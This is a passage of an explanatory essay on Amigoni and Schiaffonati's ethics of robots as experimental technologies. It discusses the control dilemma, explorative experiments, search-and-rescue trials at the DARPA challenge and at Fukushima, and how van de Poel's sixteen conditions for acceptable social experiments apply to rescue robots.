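# Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati on the ethics of robots as experimental technologies

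## Why a new robot can be seen as an experiment on society

*Ethics for robots as experimental technologies* is an article by Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati, of the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory at the Politecnico di Milano. It is about how to judge a robot's effects on society before most of them can be known. The article opens a special section on socioethical approaches to robotics in the March 2018 issue of *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*.

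Amigoni and Schiaffonati claim that autonomous robots are experimental technologies because people have too little experience operating them to estimate their social risks and benefits reliably. Using such a robot is therefore partly a way of finding out what it does. Amigoni and Schiaffonati want engineers to keep trying to foresee ethical problems, but also to run experiments and judge them by sixteen conditions. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), by the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel, derives these conditions from the ethics of research on human subjects. Amigoni and Schiaffonati use the search-and-rescue robot as their worked example.

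### The control dilemma

The proposal responds to a difficulty that David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

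Collingridge's own example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. These effects are now well known but hard to do much about, because technologies grow to depend on one another and changing one means changing many others.

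Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, supports the first half of the example better than the second. Lord Willoughby complained to the House of Lords about the dust that cars threw over roadside cottages, 215 deaths reported in the previous year's newspapers, and the damage to horse-breeding, which he feared would weaken the country's armaments. These worries were sensible, and mostly not the ones on Collingridge's list. But the car of 1908 was not all that easy to change either. Lord Montagu, a keen motorist who put the number of cars in the country at roughly 60,000, warned in the same debate that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. According to Hansard for 20 July 1908, one member of the Commons asked for every road to be tarred because getting rid of cars entirely was impossible, and a minister declined to ban cars built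 to exceed a set speed. The period in which a technology is both new and easy to change may be shorter than the dilemma suggests.

One response to the dilemma is anticipation, which means trying to foresee the consequences and design or regulate for them in advance. In value-sensitive design, for example, designers ask early on which human values, such as privacy or safety, a product will affect, and build it to respect them. In robotics, Amigoni and Schiaffonati point to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document from an initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems that the engineers' association IEEE launched in April 2016. In *Socioethical Approaches to Robotics Development* (2018), the special section's guest editors counted eleven working groups then preparing related standards.

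Van de Poel calls the aim of early anticipation laudable but gives several reasons why it falls short. The simplest is that surprises will still happen. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, give an example from nuclear power. A major American study of reactor safety in 1974 did not consider that a fire in cable insulation could start a serious accident. The next year, at the Browns Ferry plant, where candles were used to find leaks, one started a serious fire. Simulations that allowed for candles then revealed deficiencies in almost all American reactors. The analysts already had the methods they needed, but they had not thought of candles.

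Anticipation also tends to focus on scenarios that are morally thrilling but very unlikely. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", from Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, in which tiny self-replicating robots escape control and consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that this was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel argues that such scenarios distract ethicists and regulators from more important questions. He also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that effort spent on preventing expected risks often reduces people's ability to cope with unexpected ones.

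These reasons are not equally strong. The grey goo example shows that people often anticipate badly, but a defender of anticipation can answer that they should do it better, with more attention to dull and probable harms. That answer doesn't work for the candle example, because even diligent people can't list the things they have failed to think of.

The other response is incrementalism, which accepts that people know little about a technology early on and tries to keep the later stages correctable. Developers introduce the technology gradually, watch its effects and adjust the design. Van de Poel traces the idea to Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Popper preferred "piecemeal social engineering", tried out in a limited part of society, to revolutionary change. Lindblom argued in 1959 that planners with limited information can usually only "muddle through" by taking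 small steps and learning from error. Collingridge, also an incrementalist, wanted decisions to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage meanwhile, and that they can undo the damage quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite his dilemma but engage much less with his remedies, which also included keeping several technical options open and choosing designs whose performance suffers little from error.

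Croy points out that incrementalism has its own weakness, which is that nobody can estimate the costs of corrigibility in the early days of a technology. Someone has to pay for monitoring, for errors and for the time it takes to repair them. If people could not have foreseen in 1908 what cars would do to the air, they could not have budgeted for measuring it either. A policy of watching and correcting therefore relies on some prior idea of what to watch for. Croy concludes that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people can predict their effects by degrees.

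### Technology as a social experiment

Introducing a new technology gradually, while observing and correcting it, is much like running an experiment, and several writers have made this comparison. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, and proposed that the people affected should give informed consent, as patients do in a medical trial. After the Chernobyl meltdown, Weingart and Krohn (1987) applied the idea to reactors in *Nuclear Power as a Social Experiment*.

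Krohn and Weyer credit that earlier paper with essential parts of their own argument, which begins with safety research. Engineers model accidents in order to prevent them, but only real accidents can fully test the models. More generally, they argue that since the seventeenth century society has allowed scientists to make mistakes freely, on the understanding that the laboratory contains the consequences. When a test takes place in an operating power station or on a farm, the consequences are no longer contained, and society bears the risk of scientific error.

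One of their cases is Aegis, an automated US Navy system for defending ships against many simultaneous attackers. Its designers could learn how it behaved in combat only when it was used in combat. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, relying on Aegis in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian Airbus for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the system had worked properly and blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer reply that a badly constructed interface between people and machine is also a human error, made by designers who lacked reliable data about how the two behave together under realistic conditions. They add that the design had never allowed for combat in such a confined area.

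Krohn and Weyer count a change as an experiment only if it involves hypotheses about what will happen, a situation arranged so that someone can observe the effects, and an organised research process. Without the last of these, they prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". Van de Poel considers the introduction of any new technology a social experiment *de facto*, because unforeseen consequences remain likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. People may or may not turn it into a deliberate and responsible experiment. If a company sold a new robot and nobody kept track of what followed, Krohn and Weyer would presumably not call that an experiment, while Van de Poel would, and could then criticise it as a bad one. Amigoni and Schiaffonati adopt Van de Poel's broader usage, which lets him hold developers to the standards of research whether or not they think they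 are doing research.

Van de Poel has to say which technologies he means, since almost everything was new once. He calls a technology experimental if there is "only limited operational experience" with it, so that people cannot, or cannot straightforwardly, assess its social benefits and risks from experience. People may learn something from simulations and laboratory tests, but large uncertainties remain until the technology is in use. Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of spectacles, was surely experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not.

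He admits that the line between the two is hard to draw. How much experience is enough, and over how long, depends on the technology and on the effect one is worried about. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, so nuclear energy is no longer experimental in some respects. But nuclear waste has to be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, and fifty years of experience is very little compared with that. The teaching text *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* goes further and treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so that even a new bridge is experimental to some extent. Croy had raised a similar difficulty for Collingridge with the electric car, which was a new product in 1990 although people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. It seems best to ask whether a technology is experimental *with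 respect to* a given effect, and to expect the answer to change as experience accumulates.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati allow that all fields of robotics can count as experimental, but the uncertainty they have in mind belongs mainly to autonomous robots in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit the robot. There is more operational experience with industrial and medical robots in more controlled settings. They do not explain why the setting should matter so much, but the likely reason is that an engineer can learn a lot about one factory cell from a year of work in another, because the builders made the two alike, while a year of work in collapsed buildings would teach her much less about the next one.

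### What pairing means

Amigoni and Schiaffonati argue that a robot's interactions with people and its surroundings are often difficult to anticipate because they are so complex to model. Engineers should therefore supplement what they can foresee with what they learn about the robot's behaviour from experiments in real contexts. Amigoni and Schiaffonati call these explorative experiments, which engineers run without a theory good enough to predict the result. The experiments vary in realism, from mock-up settings in a laboratory to the places where people will use the robot.

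Amigoni and Schiaffonati explain why anticipation needs experiments. They say less about why experiments need anticipation, but Croy's objection to Collingridge helps their case here. Anyone who runs a trial has to decide beforehand what to measure, whom to protect and when to stop, and each of these decisions involves some anticipation.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati want experiments to supplement anticipation in addressing the ethical issues of robots' impact on society. They write that anticipation is not enough "in some cases", and in their conclusions they ask for the knowledge gained from experiments to be "paired with" it. Nor does every experiment have to be a deployment, since their range of settings starts with the laboratory mock-up. The first of the sixteen conditions permits an experiment in society only where no other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits is left.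 The guest editors of the special section therefore overstate the argument in *Socioethical Approaches to Robotics Development*, where they call it somewhat controversial and take it to mean that we can address these ethical issues *only* through real-world deployments.

The editors' reading has some basis in the paper, however. Amigoni and Schiaffonati introduce experimental technologies by contrasting them with approaches that focus on anticipation, and they present incrementalism as an alternative to anticipating ethical issues. Both phrasings follow van de Poel, who also offers gradual introduction as "an alternative to anticipation". A reader who stopped there could easily conclude that they were asking engineers to choose between anticipation and incrementalism. They use the word "synergistically", which implies that the two work together, only in the next paragraph.

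## How explorative experiments with robots work

In explorative experiments, engineers test technical artifacts without a theory that can predict the result. A technical artifact is an object that people build to fulfil a function, so it can work well or badly. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, contrasts such objects with an electron, which has no function and so cannot be a good or bad electron.

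In their 2018 article, Amigoni and Schiaffonati attribute three features to these experiments. The experiments test artifacts. Their purpose is to refine an *intervention*, the combination of knowledge and action that goes into the experiment, and to find its limits, not to test a general theory. The robot's designers often run the experiments themselves.

Explorative experiments differ from controlled experiments most in how much the experimenter controls. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system, states a hypothesis, decides which factors to vary and holds the others constant. A roboticist can do only part of this in advance. Schiaffonati gives the example of a robot travelling from A to B among obstacles that its designer did not model. If some of the obstacles are round, the robot may choose a poor response, move badly while avoiding them, or fail to carry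 out a planned action as expected. Ordinary software testing will catch some of these errors. Others depend on the surroundings, and the designer learns which features matter only by watching the robot there. The designer can then put round obstacles of several sizes into the next trial, which gives some of the control that was missing at the start.

### Searching a building after a gas leak

Schiaffonati also imagines several mobile robots searching a building after a gas leak and sending rescuers a map of where the victims are. With long-range sensors, the robots can communicate over a greater distance but move very slowly. With short-range sensors, they move faster but lose contact sooner. Schiaffonati says nobody can choose the better configuration before sending the robots in, because no framework exists for predicting how each will perform.

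This is a little too strong, since a rough calculation is possible. A robot that sees *r* metres to each side and moves at *v* metres per second sweeps about 2*rv* square metres per second. Suppose a slow robot sees 15 metres and moves at 0.2 metres per second, while a fast one sees 3 metres and moves at 0.8. In an open hall, the slow robot sweeps 6 square metres per second and the fast one 4.8. In small rooms, where walls block the view at 3 metres, the slow robot sweeps 1.2 and the fast one still sweeps 4.8. The formula also leaves out rubble, jammed doors, and the time lost when robots out of contact search the same room twice. The answer therefore depends on the inside of a building that nobody has seen since the accident, and the calculation mostly helps engineers decide what to try.

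A trial needs a task, an environment and a measure of success. Schiaffonati suggests comparing the real number of victims with the number the robots locate in a given time. Engineers might place ten dummies in a training building, allow twenty minutes, and run each configuration several times. If the fast robots found eight dummies but reported only five because they had moved out of range, the engineers would learn that poor communication was limiting the search. They might station one robot on the stairs as a relay and run the trial again. If debris stopped the wheels, they might try legs or a flying robot. These trials would improve the search without testing a general theory of searching, and a fire brigade with a very different building could not yet rely on the result.

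### Two related kinds of experiment

Philosophers and historians of science already had the idea of experimenting without a theory. In 1997 Friedrich Steinle used the word "exploratory" for experiments in which scientists look for regularities in nature without a well-formed theory to guide them. He studied early research on electromagnetism and stressed that exploratory experiments can be highly systematic. Schiaffonati writes "explorative" instead because her experimenters are investigating something they built rather than nature.

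The closer relative is what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a *directly action-guiding* experiment. It has to meet two criteria:

- The outcome that the experimenter looks for is the achievement of some desired goal of human action.
- The intervention under study is one that people might carry out outside the experiment to achieve that goal.

A clinical trial of a painkiller meets both conditions, because the desired outcome is less pain with few side effects and the intervention is a treatment that doctors could later give to other patients. An epistemic experiment instead aims to find out how the natural world works.

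Hansson's criteria cover an experiment's purpose but not the experimenter's degree of control. Doctors usually run painkiller trials under tight control, with a hypothesis and a comparison group fixed beforehand. A factory that compared two robot grippers on identical parts, with a clear prediction, would also meet the criteria without exploring much. The explorative experiment is therefore a special case, in which people want a practical result but cannot settle all the conditions in advance.

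### Exploration in published robotics

Amigoni and Schiaffonati think roboticists already work this way, and in 2016 they looked for evidence. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, surveyed the 11 papers that won a best-paper award in cognitive robotics between 2010 and 2015 at either of two large conferences, ICRA and IROS. They found many demonstrations that a robot worked, as well as measurements and comparisons, but hardly anything that fully counted as a controlled experiment. They also identified four forms of exploration:

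- **Finding out what a parameter does.** The builders of a robot that improvises jazz measured how loud its strikers were when they varied how long each one was switched on.
- **Confirming an expectation.** A team teaching a robot to describe objects by touch checked that its data captured real differences in how the objects felt.
- **Getting insight into behaviour.** A team whose robot helped a person move a table saw that the motion was smoother on the way down than on the way up, and speculated that a more sophisticated kind of motor control would help.
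- **Assessing generality.** Researchers who had trained a robot to handle food gave it tofu, which it had not met in training.

The second of these looks much like ordinary hypothesis testing. Amigoni and Schiaffonati answer that the designer's expectation isn't based on solid theory, so she can confirm it only by trying. They also admit that the boundaries between the four are fuzzy.

The survey shows that good roboticists do explore. It cannot show how common the practice is, because 11 prize-winning papers from one branch of robotics are a small and unusual sample, and none of their titles mentions rescue. It also does not show that roboticists *should* work like this, since a critic could read the same papers as evidence that the field has low experimental standards.

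### A staged disaster and a real one

The 2018 article uses two search and rescue cases, which differ in how realistic the setting was. The less realistic is the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA held the finals in June 2015. Pratt, who ran the challenge, describes the event that prompted it in *Robot to the rescue* (2013). On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers went into the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand. They reached their emergency radiation limits and had to turn back, and the hydrogen later fuelled explosions. DARPA wanted robots that could go where those workers could not.

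In the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut into a wall with a drill, do a surprise task, cross rough ground or debris, and climb stairs. DARPA also degraded the communication links to make the course more like what responders had faced at Fukushima, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Inspires Better Emergency-Response Robots*. The winning robot, from the South Korean team KAIST, finished all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, according to Discover's *The Most Epic Robot Fails of the DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

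*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how their team, WPI-CMU, performed with a two-legged Atlas robot. The team scored 14 of a possible 16 points over two days and was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a reset, meaning that nobody had to touch the robot to rescue it. It lost both points on the drill task. The team had planned to hold the drill with two hands, which was more reliable than one hand when both forearms worked, but both rarely worked at the same time. On the second day a forearm failed in the middle of the task, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. Software that estimated the forces on the robot stopped the movement before the robot fell, and an operator recovered it.

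Other teams also ran into unexpected problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course had not revealed. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, say they entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem and left it believing that the human operators were. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. This evidence comes largely from what the teams volunteered, although Atkeson and colleagues also watched the videos. They conclude that designers need to build interfaces that prevent such errors and make them easier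 to undo.

At Fukushima, the robots had worked in a real disaster. METI, Japan's industry ministry, lists four missions between April and June 2011 by PackBots, small robots from the American company iRobot. The robots opened double doors, measured radiation and took pictures inside the reactor buildings. In the unit 2 building, the air was so humid that steam fogged the camera, and a later mission had to complete the survey. The standard practice was to send two PackBots so one could support the other with communication and visibility.

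The Japanese robot Quince underwent a trial at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, in March 2011 and then worked inside the Fukushima plant, according to its developers' page (fuRo, *Quince*). At the plant, it collected temperature and humidity readings and filmed areas that people could enter only briefly, according to *Fukushima's Radioactivity-Proof Cleanup Robot*. Even so, the roboticist Behnke (2018) judged that the robots of the time could not support rescue workers effectively. They struggled with stairs and debris, had limited ability to manipulate objects, and needed highly trained operators.

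The PackBot missions count as experiments under van de Poel's broad usage, but the term is a stretch. The people who sent the robots needed radiation readings, and would presumably have sent them even if no one learned anything about robots. Still, METI's archive of the missions gave later designers some of the records that a planned experiment would have produced.

Fukushima also shows the limits of the staged course. DARPA could copy the poor communication links because responders had already met them, but a course built this way may miss problems that first appear in the next disaster. Robin Murphy, a rescue-robotics researcher profiled by Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), advises researchers not to recreate the most recent disaster in plywood and other cheap materials, which are poor stand-ins for rubble. She prefers to measure the basic characteristics of the places where rescue robots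 usually work. On the DARPA course, a robot could look for a good foothold among cinder blocks, but Atkeson and colleagues point out that on loose rubble it has to make one by pressing the material down. They thought none of the robots in the finals could have coped with a site like Fukushima.

### Is this just trial and error?

Schiaffonati wants new forms of experiment to replace the trial and error that roboticists now use. She argues that trial and error does not suit fragile or critical systems, such as flying robots that cannot survive many collisions. But a collision during an explorative experiment does just as much damage. Fragility also limited exploration at the DARPA challenge. WPI-CMU and another team skipped most of the tasks at the rehearsal because the rules there did not allow safety ropes and the teams feared that a fall would wreck their robots. WPI-CMU's robot first climbed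 a full flight of stairs in the finals.

Explorative experiments differ from trial and error in what the engineer understands afterwards. Someone who adjusts a robot until it works may not know why it works. Schiaffonati wants experiments that gradually build an account of how the system behaves in given circumstances. To do that, engineers have to state the task and how they will measure performance beforehand, change things in a deliberate order and record the failures.

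But the definition doesn't require any of this. A hobbyist tinkering in her garage also tests an artifact she designed, refines it step by step, and finds out what matters only once it is running. In 2016 Amigoni and Schiaffonati even described explorative experiments as free of "the rigorous constraints of typical experimental methodologies". They clearly favour the good habits that separate exploration from tinkering, but they have not included them in the definition.

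### When designers test their own robots

In the natural sciences, experimenters are supposed to be independent of what they study, partly to keep their prejudices out of the result. Schiaffonati accepts that designers who test their own robots lose this independence. She says they do so because robots and their surroundings are complex, which makes the robots' behaviour hard to predict. That is a good reason to test a robot, but it does not explain why the designer should do the testing. A more practical reason is that few other people know how to run or repair a prototype.

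Some evidence suggests that bias is a real problem. Amigoni and Schiaffonati note that most of the papers in their survey only hint at the repeated cycle of design and testing, and describe in detail only the final successful tests. They also warn that explorative experiments are hard to repeat, which could lead to over-optimistic readings of the results, and they leave the remedy to future work. Atkeson and colleagues write that roboticists have made many videos of convincing performances, but that most robots did poorly and often fell when the researchers did not control the test.

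This suggests letting an outsider set the test and keep the score. Designers can still operate their robots, as they did at the DARPA challenge. Sharing code and data also helps, because other laboratories can then repeat the work. NIST (2010), the American standards institute, went further by planning to involve future users. Thirty emergency responders were to help validate standard tests for robots at a Disaster City exercise and advise the developers on what responders needed. Van de Poel's condition 9, a clear distribution of responsibilities, provides an ethical reason for dividing the work this way.

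### Can a technical test reveal social effects?

The gas-leak trial counts victims but does not measure whether rescuers believe the map, whether the robots frighten the people they find, or who gets to see the footage. This matters because the 2018 article is about robots' impact on society, yet in it Amigoni and Schiaffonati set aside explorative experiments in which "nontechnical voices" take part in the evaluation. In 2016 they wrote that an experiment with autonomous robots must consider human actors and social entities as well as technical components.

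Technical tests do reveal some effects on the people who take part in them. IHMC, a team from Florida, gave its operators a warning sound when the robot was losing its balance and an automatic stop if the problem got worse. In settings where a fall was not fatal, the team found that its robot walked faster and fell less often because the operators' attitudes had changed. But those people were trained operators, and a search for dummies can't show how a robot affects victims.

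Researchers can separately consult people who were left out of a trial. For *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues held workshops to identify what stakeholders in rescue robots value and where those values conflict. Such workshops are a form of anticipation and could help engineers decide what to measure in the next trial. For example, if firefighters doubted that they would trust the robots, engineers could invite them to the training building and count how often they searched a room again after the robots had marked it as empty.

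Schiaffonati seems aware of the gap. In *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism* she calls explorative experiments crucial for addressing the ethical issues of new technology, but concedes that how to adopt the approach in practice is still an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that some effects take years to appear. If owning robots led fire brigades to train fewer people, for example, no trial in a single building could detect it.

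## Sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment, applied to rescue robots

Engineers can learn a great deal from an experiment that wrongs the people in it. Medical researchers have long worked under rules meant to prevent this, and van de Poel bases his list of conditions on those rules. The best-known rule is informed consent, which requires that everyone who takes part in an experiment understands it and agrees to it, but he does not make it his main test.

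### Why not simply ask people?

Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the test for engineering's social experiments, but Van de Poel thinks it does not work for technology. It is often impossible to identify everyone a new technology will affect, and asking each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. This matters more than in medicine because many technological risks are collective. Someone who worries about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand, but the neighbours of a chemical plant all face the same risk of explosion, and none of them can opt out alone. Consent also depends on information, and the developers of an experimental technology may not know what could happen, whereas doctors running a drug trial usually know the possible effects, if not always how likely they are.

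Martin and Schinzinger had a partial answer. Developers would publish the information a rational person would need, and a group of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel points out that if this group must be unanimous, any member could still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though it may be a good way of respecting people's autonomy. His own list of conditions includes something fairly close to majority consent.

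### From medical codes to a list for technology

Van de Poel therefore goes back to the principles behind consent. He takes four from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice, which covers both fair shares and fair procedures. He then reads three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on human beings; the 2013 Helsinki Declaration; and the 2009 US Common Rule, from which he uses only the criteria by which review boards approve research. He labels each article with the principles it expresses or that could justify it.

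Almost every article fitted, but two also specified who has a duty, so he added the label "responsibility". One is the Nuremberg rule that everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment must personally check the quality of the consent. He also noticed that the Nuremberg Code contains no specific obligations of justice. He suggests this is because its drafters were reacting to particular atrocities and nobody has revised it since, and he infers that even the underlying principles may develop over time.

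The good fit between principles and articles is weaker evidence for the four principles than it seems, because the principles are very broad and van de Poel added new ones until they covered every article. The exercise is more useful for producing a list of concrete duties than for showing that these four principles are the right ones.

He then grouped similar duties and asked whether each still made sense outside medicine. He kept almost unchanged the rule that researchers must first try other ways of getting the knowledge. He replaced the rule about avoiding death or disabling injury with a requirement to contain risks as far as reasonably possible, because nobody can promise to avoid such harm when a technology's effects are unknown. The sixteen conditions leave out the Helsinki duties to register a study in a public database and to publish its results. Both duties would have been useful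 in robotics, since most of the prize-winning papers in Amigoni and Schiaffonati's survey described only the final successful tests in detail.

His most important omission is the ratio of benefits to risks, which all three codes require to be favourable. In its simplest form, the comparison is a sum:

*expected net benefit = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) − (q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …)*

Here each *b* is the size of a possible benefit and *p* its probability, while each *h* is the size of a possible harm and *q* its probability. Van de Poel argues that people usually do not know an experimental technology well enough to list all its effects and assign their probabilities. A harm that nobody has thought of, like the candle at Browns Ferry, is missing from the sum, so the total is too high. He therefore asks only whether it is reasonable to expect social benefits.

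### Avoiding harm

Amigoni and Schiaffonati applied the finished list to search-and-rescue robots in a 2018 article, and most of the examples below come from Schiaffonati's 2022 restatement. Little other work exists on the ethics of these robots. Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, began with 429 search results and found only six papers that met their criteria. Only the 2018 article, one of the six, covered actual deployments.

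The first seven conditions specify non-maleficence:

1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Engineers should test a robot in laboratories and other controlled settings before sending it to a disaster.
2. Someone monitors the data and the risks while protecting privacy. An operator should watch the robot constantly in case it endangers a victim.
3. The people in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. Schiaffonati suggests a large red button for use when a victim is in danger.
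4. They contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. A robot that handles victims could have soft outer parts.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. The robots could start in small buildings without victims and move on to larger areas with victims in them.
6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, which means becoming so committed to one technology that switching is very hard. A team with wheeled robots may go on using them where a flying robot would work better, because changing is expensive.
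7. The experiment does not undermine resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected risks. Schiaffonati points out that trained operators have more of it than untrained, injured victims, so a risk that is tolerable in an empty building may not be tolerable in an occupied one.

A red button for stopping a rescue robot is hard to design well. In Schiaffonati's imagined gas-leak search, the fast robots have a limited communication range, so an operator could not remotely stop one that had moved out of range. A robot carrying someone down a staircase might also do more harm by stopping than by going on. Engineers would have to decide what the button should make the robot do in each task, and test that too.

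In the 2018 article, Amigoni and Schiaffonati derive another design idea from conditions 4 and 5. Rescuers could send in other robots to eliminate a robot that is doing harm, or to protect particularly vulnerable people. This might help, but these other robots would also be experimental, and their behaviour in a damaged building would be just as hard to predict.

Condition 2 creates a conflict between privacy and learning. Schiaffonati accepts that informed consent cannot protect victims' privacy in an emergency and calls for new solutions. Harbers and colleagues, whose workshops with firefighters Battistuzzi and colleagues summarise, think the benefits of gathering information in a rescue largely outweigh the harms, as long as the information stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. But this rule would keep footage from engineers who need it to improve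 the robot. Too much caution about privacy can also do harm. Battistuzzi and colleagues recount that during the 2005 terrorist attack in London, misreadings of British data-protection law contributed to a failure to share data and to mistakes in the emergency response.

Schiaffonati's reading of condition 7 is narrower than its source. Van de Poel took the condition from Wildavsky's point about coping with surprises, which suggests asking whether firefighters could still search a building themselves if the robots failed halfway through. According to Battistuzzi and colleagues, stakeholders in two of the six papers predicted that robots would replace people in the most dangerous or physically demanding missions. A fire brigade that stopped practising such searches would become less resilient, even if the robots never hurt anyone.

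### Doing good and dividing the work

Condition 8 requires that people can reasonably expect social benefits. For rescue robots, these would be more lives saved or better protection for human rescuers. Schiaffonati adds that the advantages should compensate for the risks, which partly brings back the comparison that van de Poel had left out.

If a heavy robot would probably find two victims sooner but would also probably bring down a weakened staircase, one could reasonably expect a benefit from it and still think that sending it in was a bad idea. Van de Poel partly allows for this, because he says that condition 8 largely covers the Nuremberg requirement that the anticipated results justify the experiment, in so far as people can anticipate them. It is sensible to weigh the danger to the staircase, which the engineers know about, without treating the result as a full account of the risks.

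Condition 9 requires a clear distribution of responsibilities for setting up, carrying out, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. The medical codes instead require qualified experimenters and sound methods. Van de Poel replaces these requirements because, in his view, a social experiment with technology has no clearly distinguishable, scientifically trained experimenter. Engineers, companies and governments carry it out together, and no single person is in charge of learning from it, so they have to agree on who is responsible for each task.

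Schiaffonati takes the same condition to require "a sharp distinction between scientifically trained experimenters and the subjects of experiments". She therefore assumes that there are trained experimenters, although van de Poel wrote the condition because they were absent. In the 2018 article, she and Amigoni also say that the condition specifies a separation of roles, but they do not say who the experimenters must be.

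Schiaffonati's version, with its sharp line between experimenters and subjects, suits a university trial in which researchers run the robots and volunteers play the victims, but it fits a real rescue badly. A firefighter who steers the robot carries out part of the experiment, usually without scientific training, and is also one of the people the robot could injure. Van de Poel's version doesn't require placing her on one side of the line. She might be responsible for monitoring the robot and stopping it, the manufacturer for adapting the software, and an outside body for evaluating the results. This division would also help after an accident, when it may be unclear whether the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer is to blame, as Harbers and colleagues warn in Battistuzzi's summary. Schiaffonati agrees that people should divide responsibilities clearly across the steps of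 the experiment, and her version would be better if it kept this requirement and dropped the sharp line.

### Respecting people's choices

Conditions 10 to 13 serve the same purpose as informed consent in medicine. Experimenters must inform the subjects (10), and a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment (11). Van de Poel describes this approval as a form of collective consent. He recognises that a majority could use it to impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, so he also lets the subjects influence the experiment (12) and gives them the right to withdraw from it (13). The conditions on justice provide further protection.

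All four conditions are fairly easy to meet in a training building with volunteers. In a collapsed building, nobody can explain the experiment to the people under the rubble. Schiaffonati suggests fitting the robots with lights and sounds so that victims at least notice them. This is useful, but a victim would learn only that a robot is nearby, not what risks it poses or what part she has in a trial. The signals might also frighten her. Battistuzzi and colleagues report that Harbers and colleagues think a wounded person who is trapped and alone could find a robot's sudden appearance shocking. Engineers could at least compare different signals with volunteers beforehand.

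Schiaffonati expects approval under condition 11 to be easier to get than each victim's consent. People can also give this approval before a disaster. A city council could debate the use of rescue robots while residents can still ask questions and object. However, most residents will never encounter a rescue robot, and the people who do may be visitors.

Victims cannot help to plan their own rescue, so for condition 12 Schiaffonati proposes involving former victims in deciding which experiments are most appropriate. They would know things that engineers don't, such as what a trapped person can hear. But they all survived, and may have been in a different kind of disaster, so they are imperfect representatives of future victims.

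Condition 12 is also hard to reconcile with the explorative experiment. It gives subjects influence over the evaluation, while the 2018 article leaves aside experiments in which nontechnical people help evaluate the robot. Amigoni and Schiaffonati could fairly reply that they were only limiting the scope of one article, but the experiments they discuss there do not yet meet this condition. They would need to extend the idea of explorative experiments to involve former victims.

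Schiaffonati's example for condition 13 is a conscious victim who asks not to be transported by a robot. The victim might have a good reason to refuse, such as a suspected spinal injury. But an unconscious victim cannot refuse, and a conscious one who does has to wait for human rescuers, who may come late or not at all. A patient who leaves a drug trial, by contrast, can usually go back to ordinary treatment.

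### Sharing risks and benefits fairly

Condition 14 requires experimenters to exclude vulnerable people from the experiment, give them additional protection, ensure that they particularly benefit from the technology, or combine these measures. Schiaffonati calls this condition critical for rescue robots because the victims are especially vulnerable and are also the people the robots are built to help, so excluding them would defeat the purpose.

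Rescue robots could also meet the condition in another way, because victims could benefit more than anyone else from a robot that works. But an early deployment is partly a test of whether the robot works. This makes additional protection more important at the start, and is another reason to begin in empty buildings.

Condition 15 requires a fair distribution of potential hazards and benefits. Amigoni and Schiaffonati's 2018 article applies this to a robot that decides in what order to report victims to the rescuers, or whom to try to transport first. Battistuzzi and colleagues quote this passage and add an example from Brandão and colleagues' study of fairness in robot navigation. A drone searches for victims from a base in the centre of a city, where many students live. It finds many people quickly, but they are mostly young and more likely to survive anyway than the older people who live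 further out.

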